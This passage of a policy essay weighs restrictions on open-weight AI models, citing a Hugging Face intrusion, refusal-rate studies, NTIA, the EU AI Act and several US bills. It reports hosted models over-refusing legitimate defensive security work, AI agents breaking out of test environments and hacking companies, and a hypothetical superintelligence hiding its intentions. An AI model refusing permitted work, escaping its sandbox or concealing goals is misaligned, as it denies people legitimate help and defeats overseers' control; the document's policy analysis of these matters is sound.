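The case is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct legitimate work and that an open model can be used instead, but it's weaker evidence about how much harm the open model prevented. The agents' activity ended on 13 July, and much of the analysis reconstructed what had already happened. Knowing sooner which credentials the agents had taken would have helped Hugging Face replace them, but nobody has estimated how much harm a delay of a few days would have done.

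A rule's effect would also depend on its design. The ban on American companies' use of Chinese models that officials were considering that month would have stopped Hugging Face, an American company, from using GLM-5.2, but a testing requirement for more capable future models would not have. Hugging Face writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

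One case also can't show how often this happens. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it had unusual expertise and a reason to publicise the result. A company that got help from a hosted model without difficulty would have little reason to write about it. To calculate a rate, researchers would need a sample of security incidents in which defenders tried hosted models. They would record how many investigations the models obstructed, for how long, and whether an open model solved the problem.

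*Defensive Refusal Bias* reports that models refused 12.2 percent of requests from a student cyberdefence competition. They refused most often when asked to strengthen a system's defences (43.8 percent) or analyse malware (34.3 percent). Models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. They refused none of the requests to analyse logs, the task that Hugging Face needed help with. But Hugging Face's logs were full of live attack code, so the type of task alone is a poor guide to whether a model will help.

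A modest refusal rate can disrupt many investigations. If a responder sends 20 requests and each has a 12.2 percent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is about 93 percent. That assumes refusals are independent, and the true figure is probably lower because they tend to cluster around similar requests. A single refusal may also delay the responder by only a minute if the question can be reworded. The models in the competition data date from 2024, and the count of refusals includes vague or evasive answers, so the figures may not match what defenders experience with current models.

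The same data strengthen the case for verifying defenders in advance as an alternative to open weights. Models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, against 11.6 percent of requests in which they did not. When the researchers removed the statements of permission, the refusal rate for the first group fell to 13.7 percent, apparently because models treat such statements as a sign of deception.

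Mishcon de Reya recommends this kind of tiered access. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Diana Kelley similarly says the problem was that no leading provider gave incident responders a verified way around safeguards, not that the safeguards existed. Her claim about providers is too strong, because OpenAI had been expanding its programme for verified defenders since April. But a company that discovers an intrusion at the weekend can't wait for approval, and vetted access doesn't keep the company's evidence on its own machines.

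The letter's argument is also mainly about cybersecurity. Amodei doubts that it holds in biology and thinks testing before release should settle such questions.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics also argue that restrictions on open weights protect the companies that sell closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that closed-model developers would benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others warn that this could amount to regulatory capture, in which large companies use rules to keep out competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that penalising open weights at home would favour closed systems and let other countries lead in open ones.

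The cost of compliance makes this plausible. If testing a model cost $2 million, that would be 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year and 20 percent for one that earns $10 million. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but doesn't want AI companies alone to set the threshold. An exemption based on capability would still leave a small company paying the full cost if it built a very capable model.

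A commercial motive doesn't make a claim false. If Anthropic reports that hackers used stolen accounts to break into 14 organisations, its wish to sell subscriptions doesn't affect whether they did. Motive matters more when outsiders can't check a claim or when a company chooses which cases to publish. Both apply to Anthropic's misuse reports, which rely on logs that only the company holds.

The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them, and Hugging Face distributes them. The two sides also overlap. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI, which makes most of its money from closed models, signed later. Google signed as well.

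CrowdStrike was among the first 25 signatories, so hostility to open weights is unlikely to explain the findings it has since published, which are some of the strongest evidence that attackers use DeepSeek's models. As a security company, however, it may still benefit from making attacks seem alarming.

The best response to conflicting interests is evidence from people without a stake in the result. The British and American government institutes' tests of Kimi K3 and the Cambridge study of criminal forums meet that standard better than a developer's own tests. Anthropic and other hosts could let outside researchers examine a random sample of the accounts they ban for hacking. This would show whether the published cases are typical, which readers can't judge from cases the companies select themselves.

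### Objections that evidence cannot settle

Some of the critics' objections would remain even if restrictions clearly reduced harm. Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a stronger justification when a government acts before harm has occurred, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. The first condition is partly about evidence, but the other two are about fairness and legitimacy. Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat any of these conditions as an absolute bar, and they accept some measures, such as voluntary tests before release.

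The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers restrictions a greater risk to innovation and liberty than open models are to security. It mistakenly names Claude as the model that attacked Hugging Face, but this doesn't affect its argument that government should not favour one kind of model. In the United States the dispute is also about constitutional law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the limits on a licensing system for models and finds that the First Amendment may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs.

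Most of the arguments combine a factual claim with a claim about what people are entitled to.

| Argument | Finding that would weaken it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Punish the act | Investigators can rarely trace offenders, or the harm is too great to repair | People who have done nothing wrong should not lose access |
| Attackers will switch | Harm falls after a restriction and stays lower | Very little |
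| Defenders lose their tools | Verified defenders get the same help from hosted models just as quickly | Defenders should not need a company's permission or have to share their evidence |
| Rules protect large companies | Small developers continue to publish strong models under the rules | A few companies should not control an important technology |

Identity checks raise a similar objection about privacy, because people may value being able to ask a question anonymously even if no data breach ever happens. Evidence can show how much people lose under a rule, but not whether the loss is acceptable. In the earlier invented example, a rule on open weights prevented 20 incidents a year. If it also took a useful model from 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong, 5,000 of them would lose access for each incident prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent murders but not to prevent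 spam, and they might disagree about serious fraud even if they accepted all the figures.

They might also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. On dri.es, Buytaert argues that a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected one to do so eventually. Someone more worried that a release can't be reversed might instead require the developer to show that the model is safe. If tests of the model were inconclusive, this rule would block a release that Buytaert's would allow.

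## How much proof governments have asked for

Buytaert would require a government to prove the danger before it blocks a release. The US government took much the same position in July 2024. President Biden had ordered a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises presidents on telecommunications. The resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

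### Monitoring instead of restriction

In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a chapter of its report, NTIA weighed three options for the government: restrict weights, monitor them while preparing to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose monitoring. Officials would collect evidence, evaluate it against risk thresholds, and act if a model crossed one, possibly by restricting access to certain kinds of model. In its summary, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

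Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's view that quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even for someone who could predict exactly what future models would do. If so, a government that waits to measure the added risk may never move from its default, whether that is to permit or to restrict. Thresholds were supposed to keep governments from permitting everything indefinitely, but NTIA left setting them for later.

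President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open weights and gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Some monitoring continues elsewhere, such as CAISI's tests of Kimi K3, which produce the kind of evidence NTIA wanted the government to collect. But the results can't trigger a response unless someone has decided in advance which score is too high.

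### Europe's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires less proof than NTIA did, but it also restricts developers less than a ban would. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act exempts developers from this requirement if they publish the weights under a free and open licence, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

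The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which includes reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, though a developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

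A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. The two models would be almost equally capable, and the second would exceed the threshold even if nobody had misused either.

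A compute threshold is therefore a forecast that more computation will produce a more capable model, that a more capable model will help attackers more, and that attackers will use that help. The first prediction becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 1.1 × 10^24, far below the threshold.

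Lawmakers still have good reasons to use compute thresholds. Developers know how much compute a model will use before it is finished, and regulators can check the figure before anyone is hurt. The thresholds also apply only to testing and reporting requirements, so a poor forecast of risk may create some unnecessary paperwork. That is easier to justify on weak evidence than taking a model away from everyone who uses it.

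### The American review that leaves out open weights

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that relies on tests of models' abilities instead of on compute. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. They would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) adds that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model.

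Measured ability is better evidence of danger than training compute, because it doesn't have to be predicted from compute first. But outsiders can't check a classified test, and a hacking test doesn't measure what a model can do in biology. The order also creates no power to stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require licences or advance approval. The order does tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers.

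Little is public about the resulting review. MacCarthy reports that it apparently excludes open-weight models, and attributes this partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and a group representing smaller technology companies against a ban. If he is right, the exclusion came at least partly from lobbying rather than from evidence that open models are safer. His example is Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that broke into a company during testing. Under the exclusion, the newer model could get less scrutiny than the older one because its weights would be public.

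Reviewers can measure what an attacker would have by testing an open model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the better answer to the common objection that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, which is true, but a closed model's host can withdraw the fine-tuning service.

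In September, the administration added a voluntary accord, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA signed. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. MacCarthy considers the earlier review voluntary in name only, because companies that refuse to cooperate could face export controls or other intervention.

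### What the bills in Congress would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, treats publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it and would not ban the practice. The developer of a new frontier model would have to publish a report by the day of release, including the results of any assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill also lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, so a company that had hosted a model for months might have to assess it again before publishing its weights. Adding a feature, which might include giving the model new tools, could also require a new assessment. The definitions and transparency duties in the July text do not require developers to identify their users.

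The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaping control. No attack described earlier is known to have caused harm on that scale, so officials would be acting on a forecast of harm.

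The definition also sets a baseline for marginal risk by excluding information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a rival's open-weight model that gives the same ones. But the weapons part of the definition covers only help "that is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a free model has already made it public. A court or regulator would have to decide which reading applies.

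The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Officials would have to review that threshold at least every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but the July text would only let them raise it. Those gains are a reason to lower it, since they reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model. If the threshold can't fall, a growing share of dangerous models could escape the rules.

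The bill would also give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* reports that this power would extend to models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The power could stop a company from publishing weights but would not affect existing copies.

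Trahan has since proposed a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, according to her 19 November summary, the revision would let states keep stronger laws, which the July text would have limited. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals and calls it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

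Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This reverses NTIA's burden of proof, since the developer would have to satisfy an evaluator first and inconclusive tests could be enough to delay the release. If publishing weights also requires approval, the regulator would decide while it can still keep the model out of circulation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier Senate bill, proposed in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, that would make government testing mandatory before the most powerful models reach the market. Its definition of deployment includes open-source release, so the testing requirement would cover published weights.

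The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, responds most directly to the accidents with agents. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal use and release. Developers would be liable when a model takes unintended actions against outsiders. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs justifies the bill by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. Those break-ins are good evidence for rules on internal testing, but they are not evidence about open weights, which the announcement does not mention.

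A rule can also fail to cover the incident that prompted it. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill also wouldn't work for published weights, because no developer can switch them off.

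The Stop Rogue AI Act, another proposal prompted by the same intrusion, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN. The identity checks would cover an agent's builder rather than everyone who uses a model, so ordinary users would remain anonymous.

### Britain's offence for abuse-image tools

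The British government had much stronger evidence when it proposed a narrower rule. Its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for producing child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025 and sent it to the House of Lords.

The Internet Watch Foundation had already counted AI-made images of child sexual abuse on offenders' forums, and later found models adapted to make them. The offence covers programs and files made or adapted to produce such images, so an artist could legally download Stable Diffusion but an offender could not train it on abuse imagery. Few people lose anything they are entitled to, so the rule would be defensible even if it prevented only a modest amount of abuse.

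The offence also applies to a private copy that no host can see, although the police still have to find the copy. It is less effective against someone who gets the same images from a general model that nobody has adapted.

British law had also made evidence harder to gather, because a company that tested whether its model could produce such images risked committing a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, run these tests. The change would help developers find a problem before release instead of waiting for analysts to find the images.

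### Whether to act before there is proof

Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the 2024 review of evidence on open models, also co-wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues that policy should rest on evidence and help to produce it. On this view, a lack of evidence is a reason to pass rules that generate some. Governments can encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, collect reports of incidents and protect outside researchers from legal threats.

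In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell worry about what happens while governments wait for proof. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the data that would show whether their products cause harm, and they choose what to publish. A high standard of proof also favours action on familiar, easily counted harms over harms that have never happened before.

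The history of tobacco shows that demands for proof can serve an industry, but it can't show how often early warnings are right. OpenAI, for example, feared that GPT-2 could be misused, but when it released the full model in November 2019, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions it had already published.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors also want governments to begin with rules that help people find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules. FRONTIER's incident reports would fit either proposal. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, however little damage it caused, so officials could count such cases long before one became a catastrophe.

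Such rules would produce much better evidence about hosted models and agents than about private copies, which developers can't monitor however strict the law is. For open weights, the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as computers that police seize or repeated counts on criminal forums. Police could record which model they found and whether it ran locally. Without a system like this, a government that requires proof of harm from open weights may be asking for records that nobody keeps.

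### A certain small cost against a rare large loss

The FRONTIER Act would judge a model's safeguards by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how probable and how large each is. An invented example shows how such a comparison works. Suppose that restricting a class of open-weight models for one year would cost their users $200 million in lost benefits. Without the rule there is some chance, p, of an attack that does $100 billion in damage. The rule would prevent half of such attacks, because in the other half the attackers would find a substitute. It is worth its cost if:

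p × 0.5 × $100 billion > $200 million

The two sides are equal when p is 0.4 percent.

| Chance of the attack in a year | Expected damage the rule prevents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | The rule costs four times what it saves |
| 0.4% | $200 million | Break-even |
| 1% | $500 million | The rule saves two and a half times its cost |

Two officials who agree on every other number could still reach opposite decisions if one puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.1 percent and the other at 1 percent. Ten years without a disaster would hardly help them settle the disagreement, because the probability of that is about 99 percent on the lower estimate and 90 percent on the higher.

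Better evidence about the other numbers can still change the decision. If trials and records showed that the rule prevented only 5 percent of attacks because nearly all attackers could switch to something else, the break-even chance would rise to 4 percent. Even the official who put the chance at 1 percent would then oppose the rule. The calculation also treats one loss of $100 billion as no worse than a thousand losses of $100 million. A government that fears one overwhelming disaster more than many small ones would accept the rule at a lower probability.

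### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects governments to restrict open weights eventually but argues against pushing for it now. He thinks people resent sacrifices made to prevent a disaster, then demand action, often too much, after a smaller one happens. Early action therefore takes a lot of political effort, which he would save for dangers whose first sign would come too late. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI among these, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

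He thinks criminals who use open models for hacking might do billions of dollars in damage, but that governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He makes a similar argument about biological attacks. The median number of deaths in the biological attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists is zero, and he expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an early attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring a ban. Until then, people would own models that no company can take away, and defenders might prove him wrong about the danger.

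Alexander himself raises the main counterargument, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the small improvement and the enormous one. He answers that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone should get people's attention. The median death toll is also weak support for his argument, because even if most attacks kill nobody, one can still kill thousands.

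A more basic reply is that nobody can recall published weights. A ban after the first disaster could stop the next release, but attackers would still have the model they had just used. Alexander's plan works only if the model that causes the small disaster is too weak to cause a large one, and the ban arrives before anyone releases a stronger model.

The warning also has to be recognisable. Investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used or where it ran, so a first attack with a private copy might look like an ordinary crime. The government then has to act quickly. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though its emergency powers would start almost immediately. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, after 18 months people could download models about a year ahead of the best closed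 models that existed when the law passed.

The Hugging Face intrusion partly tested how fast governments react. It led to several bills within months, as Alexander's theory predicts, but Congress had not passed any of them by 4 December. The intrusion killed nobody and involved closed models, so a deadly attack using an open model might bring a much faster response.

The earlier example can include the choice to wait. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a small disaster comes before the large one, and that a ban passed then would work as well as one passed today. Acting now would add protection only in the other 20 percent of cases, so the break-even chance would rise from 0.4 to 2 percent. But if copies had already spread so widely that the later ban was only a quarter as effective, the break-even chance would fall to 0.5 percent, close to the 0.4 percent that applies when no warning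 is expected.
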